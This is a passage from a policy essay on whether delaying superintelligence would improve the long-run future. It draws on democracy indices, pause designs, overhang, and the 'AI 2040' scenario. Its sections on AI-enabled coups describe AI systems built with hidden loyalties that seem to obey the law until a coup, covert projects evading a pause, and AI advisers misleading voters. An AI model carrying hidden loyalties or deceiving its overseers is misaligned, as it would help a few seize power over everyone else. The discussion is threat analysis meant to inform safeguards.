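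The two measures conflict less than their headlines suggest. EIU compares 2025 with 2024 and gives each country equal weight, while V-Dem's most alarming figures cover decades and count people rather than countries. Based on V-Dem's data, Our World in Data reports that the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025. India's 1.4 billion people account for most of the fall, but EIU still classes India as a flawed democracy.

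Some political scientists doubt that democracy has declined much. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng relied on facts that anyone can check, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, rather than on expert opinion. That rate had stayed about the same since the late 1990s, and leaders weren't evading term limits more often. More journalists were being jailed for their work, but fewer were being killed for it. Little and Meng suspect that news coverage of democratic decline has led experts to rate countries more harshly. Their data end around 2021, before the recent changes in the United States, and they accept that leaders may have switched to subtler methods that such facts don't capture.

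If V-Dem is right, the decline would change the best date for superintelligence. As a rough model, suppose the quality of a surviving future is proportional to V-Dem's population-weighted score when superintelligence arrives. If the score fell by 1.6% a year, a ten-year delay would lower quality by about 15%. Better laws, values and knowledge would have to raise quality by about 18% over the same decade to offset that loss.

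The best time to end a delay is when another year of preparation would add less than another year of decline would take away. If preparation adds 5% in the first year, and each later year adds a tenth less than the year before, the best delay is eleven years with a decline of 1.6% a year and eighteen years with a decline of 0.8%. With a decline of 5% or more, waiting isn't worthwhile.

The model assumes that the decline continues, but countries often recover. Nord and colleagues found 18 countries becoming more democratic, ten of which are reversing an earlier decline. If a low point is temporary, that is a reason to delay superintelligence until it has passed, because whoever holds power when superintelligence arrives may keep that power. Amodei's two extra years, for example, could determine which American president is in office when it arrives. V-Dem hadn't yet re-scored American elections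 in 2025, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies*, so its figures leave out the next big test, the 2026 midterms.

Recovery may be harder for weak states. Since EIU's index began, seven countries have risen out of its authoritarian category and thirteen have fallen into it. The countries that improved most since 2011 often did so in only one of the index's five areas, while many of those that declined most got worse in at least three.

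### How speed concentrates power

People who fear concentrated power can also argue for slowing AI development. Anyone who wants to seize a country has always needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep working, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev but failed within three days, partly because elite troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament. An AI system that could do the soldiers' and officials' jobs wouldn't refuse unless its developers had trained it to refuse.

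Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar analyse this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Forethought's summary lists three ways it could arise. Developers could make AI systems loyal to one leader instead of to an institution. They could also give the systems loyalties that nobody else can detect, so an army might buy robots that seem to obey the law until the coup. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

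Sole access is the danger that depends most on speed. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* explains that a company that starts a year behind stays about a year behind when progress is steady, but the first company to reach a sudden speed-up can pull many years ahead. For example, if the leader is three months ahead when AI research starts to move five times as fast, it will have made fifteen months' worth of ordinary progress by the time its competitor reaches the point where the speed-up began. The leader might then have an AI that can break into any ministry's network, while its competitor has one that helps hackers.

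MacAskill describes how such a lead could turn into political power without a coup. The organisation that builds superintelligence has to decide whom the AI obeys, and the obvious answer is the organisation's board. The board would also interpret any constitution the AI follows and decide when to change it. If superintelligent workers soon did 99% of the economy's work, the board would be close to a world government, even if it chose to hand its power back.

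A slower rise would give others time to resist. Competitors could catch up, judges could hear cases and employees could warn the public. Foreign governments would also have more influence. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control essential parts of the supply chain for advanced chips, and new factories take years to build. MacAskill expects this control to give them considerable bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion. If the explosion lasted five years instead of one, they could use that power for longer.

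Goldstein and Salib think people exaggerate the danger of permanent dominance. No institution has ever had uncontested military and economic power over the world, and elections, separate branches of government and individual rights exist largely to prevent it. They also point out that early winners don't necessarily keep their advantage. Standard Oil once dominated the American oil industry, but competitors weakened it and the government broke it up.

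That is a good argument about a slow transition. John D. Rockefeller founded Standard Oil in 1870, Congress passed the first federal antitrust law in 1890, and the Supreme Court ordered the company's breakup in 1911. The same courts would have much less time to stop an AI company that took over an industry in one year. If liberal institutions work as well as Goldstein and Salib believe, that is a strong reason to give them time.

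Some dangers remain even if development is slow. A ruling party with fifteen years could replace its soldiers with loyal machines one regiment at a time, without doing anything sudden enough to cause alarm. A pause also makes cheating more valuable, because a secret project gains a full year's lead for every year it runs while everyone else has stopped.

### How much central power each design needs

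Whether a slowdown spreads or concentrates power depends largely on how it is enforced. The table lists the main designs roughly in order of how much central power they need, with guesses at how much time each could add.

| Design | Power it needs | Possible delay |
|---|---|---|
| Companies pace themselves | Access for outside evaluators | Weeks to two years |
| National rules for AI research | A regulator in each country | Months to years |
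| Agreed limits on new chips and power stations | Inspectors who count large, visible sites | Years |
| A cap on computing power for training | Inspectors inside data centres | Years |
| One country or coalition leads and goes slowly | Control of most advanced AI | As long as the lead lasts |
| A halt led by the United States and China | Control of chips and research | Years to decades |
| A long reflection | Worldwide control of radical technologies | Centuries |

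The designs that need the least political power mostly produce the shortest delays. Limits on chip factories and power stations may be an exception. Satellites can see power stations, so two rival governments could check on each other without creating an authority above them both. MacAskill suggests that the United States could pledge to limit how much generating capacity it adds each year and keep to that limit, in the hope that China would do the same. But such limits would do little to slow progress that comes from better software.

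Letting one country or coalition lead requires no global authority, but it puts one government or project far ahead of everyone else. MacAskill would reduce this danger by dividing the lead among several companies or a coalition of democracies. Who owns the AI also matters. Goldstein and Salib compare a government that taxes privately owned AI with one funded by its own oil. The first depends on its citizens to keep producing and paying tax, while the second can ignore most of its citizens. A government that ran the only superintelligence project itself would be more like the oil-funded one.

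The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears that superintelligence would kill everyone, has proposed one of the strictest designs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues describe a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit dangerous research and the scale of AI training. People could still use current AI for safe purposes. Verification is central to the plan because the two governments don't trust each other. Their rivalry would also be a useful check on how either used its powers.

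Rivals can also cooperate at other people's expense. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised five nuclear powers, the countries that had tested a weapon before 1967. Its members agreed to it for 25 years, then extended it indefinitely in 1995, and the same five countries still have their special status. The treaty probably made the world safer, but it also shows how an agreement to contain a technology can preserve some countries' advantage over others.

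An agreement on AI might preserve governments as well. MacAskill suggests that China might accept American leadership in return for guarantees of its sovereignty, because its leaders fear that a victorious United States would dismantle the Communist Party. Such a guarantee could help the party stay in power indefinitely. He is also hopeful that world leaders will want a slowdown, since people at the top rarely want to risk a new world order. Barnett's side distrusts a slowdown because it appeals to leaders for this reason.

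### Safeguards against entrenchment

Some safeguards could reduce these dangers without giving up the extra time. One is to define the inspectors' powers narrowly, for example by letting them measure how much computing power a site uses but not read what its customers write. The law could also forbid police and tax officials to use what the inspectors find. Separate bodies could inspect sites, punish violations and change the rules, so that no agency could extend its own powers. A slowdown that ends unless governments renew it would avoid Hanson's veto problem, although it would also let a single government end it too early.

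Governments could award training permits by auction or lottery each year, instead of giving them to whoever trained the largest models before. Companies would then have a smaller privilege to defend, though an auction would favour the richest. Smaller countries could have seats on the body that sets the limits.

Forethought's essay recommends requiring AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, with security strong enough to constrain even a company's senior executives. It also suggests that armies buy AI from several suppliers and that more than one branch of government oversee it. During a slowdown, these safeguards would need to cover models that companies use only internally. Otherwise the leading company's staff could keep sole access to the best AI while everyone else waited.

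A slowdown could also postpone decisions that would make a temporary lead permanent. The sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so the first company or country to collect much of it could outgrow all the others without using force. MacAskill suggests that governments agree not to claim resources in space for now. They would give up little by agreeing today, because few expect to be able to use those resources soon.

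Most of these safeguards depend on legislatures and courts that can stand up to a president or a rich company, and on voters who can find out what is going on. In countries that already lack them, MacAskill suggests developing communication tools that governments can't easily censor. In the United States, Congress would have to write many of the safeguards, and its power to constrain the president fell more sharply in 2025 than any other V-Dem measure of American democracy.

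## Whether delay only postpones the same transition

A slowdown might only postpone the same transition, without improving institutions or entrenching anyone. This could happen if people didn't use the extra time. If Congress accomplished little more in ten extra years than it would have in two, superintelligence would arrive amid the same rivalries and half-finished laws. People might also use the time well but lose what they had gained once superintelligence changed the world.

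### Deadlines and crises

People often leave work until just before a deadline, so giving them more time can mean they do less. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir published in 1992, students could earn $5 by returning a completed long questionnaire. Of those with five days, 60% returned it, compared with 42% of those with three weeks and 25% of those with no deadline. Alvin Roth and his colleagues saw something similar in bargaining experiments, where many deals came in the last seconds before the deadline.

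The year 2000 computer problem is closer in scale to AI. Many older programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Some programmers warned about this in the 1970s, but most governments and companies made their repairs in the second half of the 1990s. Another decade of warning would probably have changed little, but the repairs did get done, largely because everyone knew the deadline.

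Nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive, and some kinds of slowdown wouldn't set a deadline either. The 2026 post *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* proposes that as much progress as was made in 2025 should take five to ten years, and that this pace should continue until superintelligence exists. Nobody would have to decide when it was safe to end a pause, but legislators would have no date to work towards. A commenter on the post would rather halt at each level of ability until there is broad agreement that scientists understand the strongest existing systems. Companies that wanted to train the next model would then have a reason to help scientists reach that understanding.

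Crises can matter more than deadlines. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that problems, proposed solutions and political moods develop largely separately. When a disaster or an election brings them together, a "policy window" opens, usually briefly, and people with a proposal ready can get it passed. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones (1993) described the resulting pattern as long periods of little change broken by sudden shifts. American nuclear power, for example, had steady government support for about two decades, then lost much of it within a few years once its critics found officials and judges who would listen.

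On this theory, calm years achieve little by themselves, but a longer transition might contain more windows. If windows opened at random, once every five years on average, the chance of at least one would be 33% in two years and 86% in ten. Elections can also open windows, and they would keep their usual timetable during a slowdown. But AI opens many of the windows for AI policy, as the release of ChatGPT did in late 2022. If slower progress brings fewer shocks each year, a slowdown might bring no more of these windows in total. Reformers would still have longer to prepare between them, and a law passed in one window could take effect before the next generation of models arrived.

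### Competition and catching up

When a slowdown ends, companies and countries may go back to racing, perhaps more fiercely than before. Suppose one company is six months ahead and a pause bars anyone from going beyond that company's current level. Its competitors reach that level six months later, and when the pause ends, they all start from the same point. That would spread power more evenly, but the former leader could no longer take extra time for caution without falling behind.

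In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose argues that progress in countries outside a pause would limit how long it could last. As they caught up, pressure would grow to end the pause at once rather than gradually. This is a strong objection to a pause in a few countries, but a weaker one to an agreement that includes all the leading countries. Inspectors who had spent years monitoring such an agreement could also keep monitoring a slower race after the pause ended.

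Progress may also speed up after a pause if chips and training methods have kept improving in the meantime. Researchers call this stored-up potential an "overhang". AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares two simple models. In one, progress resumes at its old rate, so a five-year pause delays everything by five years. In the other, companies catch up to where they would have been without the pause.

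The difference matters because the last years before superintelligence are probably the most useful ones. The table uses an invented example in which superintelligence is six years away at the ordinary pace, and most of the hard decisions come in the final three years' worth of progress. Governments immediately pause development for five years. In the third row, AI then progresses at double speed until it makes up half of the lost five years. In the last row, it makes up all five years in one jump.

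| What happens | Years until superintelligence | Years before the final stretch | Years in the final stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Old pace resumes | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Half the lost ground made up | 8.5 | 6.5 | 2 |
| All of it made up at once | 6 | 5 | 1 |

If companies recover half the lost progress, people gain 3.5 early years and lose one late year. This helps only if a late year is worth less than 3.5 early ones. Davidson guesses that a late year is worth ten early ones, in which case the pause does harm. If companies catch up completely, superintelligence arrives on its original date and people lose two of the three years they needed most. This is worse than only postponing the transition, because they have a third of the time to make the same decisions.

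After a delay, AI development seems unlikely to catch up completely with its old trend. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reports a search through several hundred graphs for a technology that sprang back to its old trend after outside events had halted it, which found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which hardly advanced between 1939 and 1963, at first because of the war. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years but did not quite reach the old trend.

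The same post suggests some reasons for this. Governments tend to extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules. Investors and talented students move to other fields. Chip makers that lose a large customer have less money and less reason to improve their chips. AI Impacts adds that AI progress leads to more progress by bringing in revenue, user data and tools that help researchers, and a pause would interrupt all of these. But few technologies depend as heavily on one fast-improving input as AI does on chips, so the historical search is only moderate evidence.

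Belrose notes that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it would quadruple during a five-year pause. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used for the largest training runs was growing four- or five-fold a year, so the overhang from better chips alone would make up roughly one year of the growth missed during the pause. The rest of the growth came mostly from higher spending, and companies would have to build data centres before they could catch up that way. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a very large one takes one to three years to build.

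Training methods might not improve quickly during a pause either. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures AI progress by how long the software tasks that AI can complete take people. In its model, better training methods come from experiments, which need computing power. If the growth of computing power halves, progress on this measure halves too. Under OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028, the model projects that AI able to complete month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

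If this is right, stopping the growth of all research computing would also nearly stop improvements in training methods, so little overhang would build up. But the model assumes that progress is limited by computing power rather than by the work of researchers or AI systems. METR's finding that help from AI explains most of Anthropic's recent acceleration makes that assumption doubtful.

The design of the slowdown therefore matters a great deal. A cap on training alone would let companies keep building data centres to serve users, then turn all those chips to training when the cap ended. Limits on chips and power stations would leave much less room for catching up. Leicht argues in *Press Play To Continue* that AI has little or no overhang (hardware capacity that training has yet to exploit) today because each advance has come at the edge of what hardware allows. A training cap could create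 one. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that limiting only research into training methods probably wouldn't work, because many past methods helped more when developers used more computing power.

Governments could also raise a ceiling a little each year instead of removing it all at once. Belrose doubts that they would manage this, and that doubt is reasonable because several countries would be arguing over the timetable.

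### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023) called for a six-month pause and set out what people should do in that time. Companies and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, and developers would work with policymakers to speed up seven kinds of governance. The dates of the first substantial steps on each request give some idea of how much anyone could have done in six months.

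| Request | First substantial step | Months after the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Public money for safety research | Britain sets aside £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models | 1 |
| Tracking of powerful models and large computing clusters | An American executive order requires companies to report them | 7 |
| Authorities dedicated to AI | The EU's AI Office opens; it can enforce its rules on general-purpose models from August 2026 | 11; 40 |
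| Shared safety protocols | Sixteen companies make voluntary commitments in Seoul | 14 |
| Marking of synthetic content | Chinese labelling rules take effect | 29 |
| Independent audits | Illinois passes its law; yearly audits start in 2028 | 40; 57 |
| Liability for harm | The EU extends product liability to software, including AI | 45 |
| Institutions to cope with economic and political disruption | Nothing comparable so far | – |

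Only the British money arrived within six months. When the period ended, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) cited a stronger draft of the EU's law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. These suggested that there was an opportunity to change policy, but the work was unfinished. Six months later, Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024) still described the race to build AI as out of control and unregulated.

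Two years would have been enough for first steps on four of the eight requests. But the commitments in Seoul were voluntary, the AI Office did not yet have the power to enforce its rules on models, and President Trump revoked the American reporting order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after President Biden signed it. The binding rules that have lasted took between 29 and 57 months to come into effect, so a five-year pause might have been long enough for all of them.

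This is a weak test, because no pause took place. Futurism's *Steves Unite* notes that the letter "pretty much did nothing" and that OpenAI went on to release GPT-5. Elon Musk, who signed it, announced his own AI company less than four months later. The dates therefore reflect what governments did while AI kept improving, and a real pause could have made them earlier or later. Officials would no longer have been dealing with a technology that kept changing, and companies could have assigned more staff to safety protocols. But the shock of new models also made politicians pay attention, and in a quiet year they might have turned to something else.

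A six-month pause might also have changed very little inside the companies. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI wasn't yet training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Pause For Thought*, his account of a debate about pausing, that the organisers couldn't find anyone to defend the six-month version, partly because the companies needed that long to prepare their next large models anyway.

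Biologists once did much better with a similar amount of time. In 1974 they called a temporary halt to experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. In February 1975, about seven months later, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the halt with strict guidelines. Officials have since relaxed some of them, but according to AI Impacts the rules are still stricter than before the halt. About 140 people attended the meeting, most of the research depended on public funding, and little commercial money was at stake yet. The scientists also had a narrow task and a deadline. An AI pause with those features would have a better chance of producing results than six months of general reflection.

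### How early decisions could last

Even if people use the time well, their work may not outlast the arrival of superintelligence. The American reporting order didn't survive one change of president. Many people expect the effects of any present action on the distant future to fade in the same way. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, by MacAskill, responds to this view.

He sets three conditions. The effect must be one that could easily not have happened, it must last for a good part of civilisation's future, and people must be able to predict whether it makes that future better or worse. A ten-year delay, for example, would almost certainly change who leads the world's governments when superintelligence arrives. But if nobody can predict whether the later leaders would be better, that change gives no reason for or against delay, however long it lasts.

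MacAskill expects AI systems that enforce a constitution to be one cause of lasting effects. Two rival countries could also use such systems to enforce a treaty on each other. Each would need to verify that the other's police and military AI would obey the treaty, which would require a much better understanding of how AI systems work internally. Such a treaty could divide power to suit conditions at the time of signing and then preserve that division.

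Rulers might also stop dying. Stalin's death in 1953 allowed his successors to free prisoners and denounce him. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who could copy his mind, or train an AI to imitate him closely, and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Medicine that prevented ageing would have a similar but milder effect. It would also give leaders a selfish reason to hold on to power, since they could enjoy it for much longer.

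Younger generations have been another source of change. If most new minds are digital, their makers will choose what those minds want. A dictator who designed the population would not need to spy on it, because nobody would want to rebel. Change could also stop in a democracy if well-meaning parents and companies gave every new mind the moral opinions of the day. Adults might also alter their own minds, for example by making their faith or party loyalty impossible to shake.

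The allocation of space could last longest. If star systems are far easier to defend than to attack, whoever owns one first can keep it. If ownership went to whoever arrived first, the groups with the most powerful technology at the time would own nearly everything, while an auction would give nearly everything to the richest. Forethought's essay estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies, so deciding how to allocate space could become urgent soon after superintelligence.

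These mechanisms are plausible but untested. No one has shown that an AI system can keep the same goal through centuries of retraining, and nobody knows whether defence will be easier than attack between stars. Leaders who could fix their values forever might decide not to. There is better historical evidence that rulers want to make their beliefs permanent than that they can. Rulers have tried many times, and a few have destroyed the competing beliefs. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, in 1209, and the sect had disappeared by 1350.

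If MacAskill is right, a delay affects the long run mainly by changing who holds power and property during those few years, and what they tell their AI systems to protect. The Illinois audits could affect the world in a million years only indirectly, if they stopped a company from secretly building AI loyal to its chief executive. The reader's response *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* similarly concludes that many of MacAskill's proposals may have no effect, but that on average they should help if decisions made this century do last.

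### Whether everyone would reach the same place

Even lasting decisions make no difference to how good the future is if people would reach a good future from any starting point. For example, a dictator with superintelligent advisers might eventually work out what makes a future good and then create it. If so, delaying superintelligence to keep the dictator out of power would gain little in the long run. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by Moorhouse and MacAskill, reports that a surprising number of people who read its drafts held this view.

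The best argument that delay only postpones the same transition is that moral thinking may be too hard for human brains. Bostrom compared the greatest philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, just able to do it at all. Much moral disagreement also comes from disagreement about facts. Two people may differ over euthanasia only because they expect different consequences from legalizing it, and superintelligent advisers could tell them who was right.

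Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this would be enough. People now agree about health and wealth largely because both help with almost any aim. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only getting what one wants will both build hospitals. With unlimited technology, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss, which the second would consider nearly worthless. Outside pressure also creates some of today's agreement. In 1890, the Mormon church gave up polygamy under intense pressure from the American government, after its president reported a revelation.

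People may not want to be persuaded by their advisers, either. Politicians already choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of someone buying a birthday present for their partner. After countless years of ethical reflection, this person might conclude that the money should go to strangers in greater need, but few people would give up the present because they might reach that conclusion.

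Greater wealth might also make people more generous, since a person needs only so many houses. Someone a million times richer than they are today might spend nearly everything on helping others. The evidence so far is discouraging. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would produce roughly $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that. Some selfish wishes also have no natural limit, such as wanting ever more years of life, more copies of oneself, or more galaxies than a rival.

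These arguments make universal agreement look unlikely, but they are weaker against the hope that a few people will reach the right moral beliefs. Billionaires today still have plenty to buy and no superintelligent adviser to explain what their money could achieve, so their giving may not show what rich people would do later. And if moral beliefs have any pull of their own, a small number of people may still reach the right ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept this, and think trade could then achieve much of what universal agreement would.

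### Whether trade would make up for bad values

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this kind of trade to a multi-millionaire trying to buy every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. The collector could acquire most of them with a tiny share of the world's wealth, because hardly anyone else cares so much about having them. Similarly, one group might be content to turn the Milky Way into a comfortable human society while another used all the other galaxies to create as many happy minds as possible, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. A minority that cared about digital minds could also pay the indifferent majority to treat those minds well.

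People with different values also have a reason to bargain before anyone wins. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that compromise can be better for each side than fighting for everything. If two equally strong groups fight, each has a 50% chance of getting its way completely. An agreement that gives each 70% of what it wants is better for both. Such agreements exist when the groups want different things, or when the same resources can serve both. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom could create minds that have both.

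If trade works this well, a slowdown doesn't have to improve most people's values. The minority Moorhouse and MacAskill have in mind could be as small as one person in a million, which is a much easier target than the moral progress of a whole society. But this also weakens the case for delay, because free trade might produce a good result even after a rushed transition.

But trade depends on conditions that a rushed transition could destroy. If a handful of people hold all the power, the minority that is right may have nothing to trade with. If the majority decides everything by vote, it can ban what a minority values most, even when the majority would lose almost nothing by allowing it. Timing also matters, because people who want only a comfortable life would settle for a modest share if they bargained today, but once they had that, they might want all the galaxies they could get.

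Threats are the most serious danger. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture millions of them unless people who do care handed over their resources. If bad things count for more than good ones, or take fewer resources to produce, carrying out even a few such threats could cancel most of the future's value. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied this closely, and little public work exists, partly because discussing threats may encourage them.

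Trade also fails when both sides want the same resources for different purposes. Two groups that each want to fill every galaxy with their favourite experience have little to offer each other. Forethought's essay gives a rough guess of how much competition the right view would face. If one person in a thousand is altruistic, altruists would make up only about 1% of the people whose wishes never run out. If everyone owned an equal share, altruists would start with about 1% of that group's resources, and they might disagree about how to use them.

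The hope for trade therefore changes which early decisions matter most. Extra years would help if people used them to spread power widely, outlaw extortion and protect minorities, even if hardly anyone's moral opinions improved. While working on these arguments, MacAskill raised his estimate of the expected value of surviving futures from less than 1% of what it could be to between 5% and 10%.

### When delay would make a lasting difference

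The two parts of the objection give four possible results:

| | Choices made around the transition last | Those choices fade |
|---|---|---|
| People use the extra time well | A better long-run future | Some better years or decades, then the same future |
| People don't use it | The same lasting choices, made later | The same future, later |

Delay improves the quality of the future only if people use the extra time well and the results last. Suppose there is a 30% chance that they use it well and, if they do, a 30% chance that the results last. The chance of both is 9%. For someone who values the future equally whenever it occurs, that is easily enough to justify a ten-year delay, because ten years is a tiny part of a very long future. For someone who discounts value by 1% a year simply because it comes later, the delay would be worthwhile only if it made the future more than twice as good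 in the 9% of cases where it worked. Both conclusions assume that delay does no harm when it fails to help, which would be false if a pause ended in a sudden jump in AI capabilities or entrenched a bad government.

Some evidence about whether people use the time that delay gives them will arrive soon. Europe's duties for high-risk systems should begin in December 2027, and the Illinois audits in 2028. If legislators postpone them again, or the auditors lack qualified staff, further delay of the same kind would look less valuable. Draft legislation on digital minds and space resources, written before the next crisis creates a chance to pass it, would be an encouraging sign. For a pause, the best sign would be a short list of tasks, with someone responsible for each and a rule that development stays paused until they are done.

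It is harder to know in advance whether results would last. Rules that survive the election of politicians who dislike them are more likely to be in force when superintelligence arrives. Researchers could test whether AI systems keep their goals when developers copy and retrain them many times, since MacAskill's most important mechanism depends on AI systems doing so. Researchers could also give AI systems different moral starting points, let them reflect for a long time in different ways, and see whether the systems end up agreeing. If the systems reliably agreed, and people were willing to follow them, it would matter much less who was in charge at the start.

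## A worked case: delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040

Few people who propose a slowdown explain in detail what they would do with the extra years. The most detailed account is *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, in which the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* calls this "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. A scenario can show whether a set of measures fits together, but it isn't evidence that events would go this way. The project puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%. Even if it happened, the project's director, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, according to an 80,000 Hours interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

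Most of the authors' reasons for delay concern the loss of human control. But they also expect the extra years to spread power and income more widely, help people reason about politics, and leave time to decide what AI should value and who should own the stars.

### From the agreement to the handover

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, summarises the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). In the late 2020s, the American government realises that it can't control AI while racing China, and proposes joint regulation. The two countries take control of the supply of new chips, track down existing ones, and inspect each other's data centres. Companies must publish how they train their models, but not the models themselves.

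This agreement is meant to prevent one company or president from controlling all of the best AI. If nobody can go beyond a shared limit and everyone can read the leaders' methods, other companies and countries will catch up. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that the public also deserves to know exactly which values developers put into their systems. If the deal broke down, data centres built after it was signed would be destroyed, so that nobody could resume the race with far more computing power than before.

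From the early 2030s, the two governments raise the limit together. Existing companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba train the new models and sell access to them worldwide. Other countries accept the rules in return for access, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth, but they get no real vote. Thomas Larsen, another author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year, which would give courts and schools some experience with each stage.

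In the mid-2030s, the governments halt AI progress at about the level of the best human experts. Millions and later billions of AIs at this level do most of the world's work, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans still have a paid job. Governments sell permits for computing power and robots, and use the money to pay everyone a "citizen's dividend". It starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices.

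The later figure is hard to believe. For about 340 million Americans, it would total $544 trillion a year, or roughly 17 times the American economy of 2026. The agreement limits growth to one doubling a year, so even after four years of growth at that limit, the dividend would equal about everything the economy produced. Prices fall so fast in the scenario that comparisons are difficult, but even a dividend a tenth as large would give a family of four $640,000 a year.

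Séb Krier, an AI policy researcher, doubts that growth would be nearly so fast. He thinks Plan A moves too quickly from AIs that can do a task to robots that are reliable, legal and part of a working business. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that he doesn't engage with the detailed economic arguments. If Krier is right, the dividend would be smaller and more people would keep their jobs.

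That might not be entirely bad for the quality of the future. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggested that egalitarian values may have spread because modern economies need educated and willing workers. In the scenario, that need disappears several years before superintelligence arrives. People would be rich, but they would depend on a payment that legislators could cut, and they could no longer resist by going on strike.

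### Better reasoning and better values

In the scenario, voters and politicians get much of their good sense from AI. Today's forecasting tools develop into many kinds of advisers that people use to predict a policy's effects. The authors hope that trustworthy AIs could convince voters that policies such as the dividend would work, and that the alternative was mass poverty or rule by a few technology owners.

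Forecasts are easier to check than moral advice because people can see whether they came true. An AI that had predicted wages accurately for eight years would deserve some trust. The time to build such a record is one of the clearest benefits of the delay, since a one-year transition would be too short. But accurate wage forecasts wouldn't show that the AI was right about whether a digital mind can be property.

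An AI adviser that can convince people of the truth can also mislead them. The proposed solution is a heavy tax on AI persuasion, which Krier considers absurd. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* admits that this solution isn't ideal and welcomes improvements.

During the halt, other AIs work on making AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend for them (alignment), while people debate what those aims should be. AIs might follow their government's orders, serve the general will of humanity, or look for moral truth on their own. Alexander expects no single answer. He thinks each country would probably choose values for its AIs or leave the choice to companies and individuals, and the AIs would then settle conflicts by bargaining. The plan therefore relies more on trade between people with different values than on moral agreement, so it needs protection against extortion.

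A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement complained that the scenario never explains how AIs become good at philosophy. One of the authors conceded that this may be very difficult and might not happen by default, and wished they had thought about it more carefully. The author's main answer was that many people would have years with roughly human-level AIs and would hopefully make progress. Kokotajlo doesn't expect AI to speed up moral and political change as much as research. He said in the interview that the AIs might think a hundred times as fast as people, but people would still have to change their own minds at the usual speed, with some help from their advisers. A five-year halt would then bring more than five ordinary years of moral change, but far less than five hundred.

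The halt would also raise a moral problem. Billions of AIs that can do anything a human expert can would spend years working for people while confined to data centres. If they can suffer, this could be a wrong on the scale of factory farming. Another commenter asked for at least a paragraph on AI consciousness and welfare. The scenario does include rewards for AIs that cooperate, but mainly to make them more useful and less dangerous.

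### Handing over, and dividing space

Around 2040, when people are very sure that AIs are trustworthy, they give the AIs the final say over a few dangerous powers. Elected and unelected leaders continue to make everyday policy. But if a president attempted a coup and ordered a nuclear strike, the AI in charge of the missiles would refuse.

The handover protects the future from coups and wars, but it is also a deliberate form of lock-in, close to MacAskill's example of AI systems that enforce a constitution. Whether it improves the future depends on whether the AIs protect people's ability to change their minds or only preserve whatever arrangement exists in 2040.

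The date of superintelligence isn't fixed. Alexander says it follows soon after the handover only to keep the story moving. He thinks that if the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure of their work, people should give them that long.

The authors put their rules for space in an epilogue and a supplement because they worried that describing galaxy auctions would put off policymakers in Washington. According to commenters, everyone would get a ticket to an equal share of the reachable universe, which they could keep or sell, and the rules would forbid slavery and torture everywhere. An equal start would be fairer than ownership by whoever arrived first, and it would give minorities something to trade with.

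The rules would still leave a lot undecided. The supplement acknowledges that slavery and torture are hard to define, and that superintelligence might help. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why the delegates wouldn't have their AIs work out what an ideal civilisation looks like before they negotiated. A co-author agreed that this was basically the right approach, and said they had wanted to describe a concrete result.

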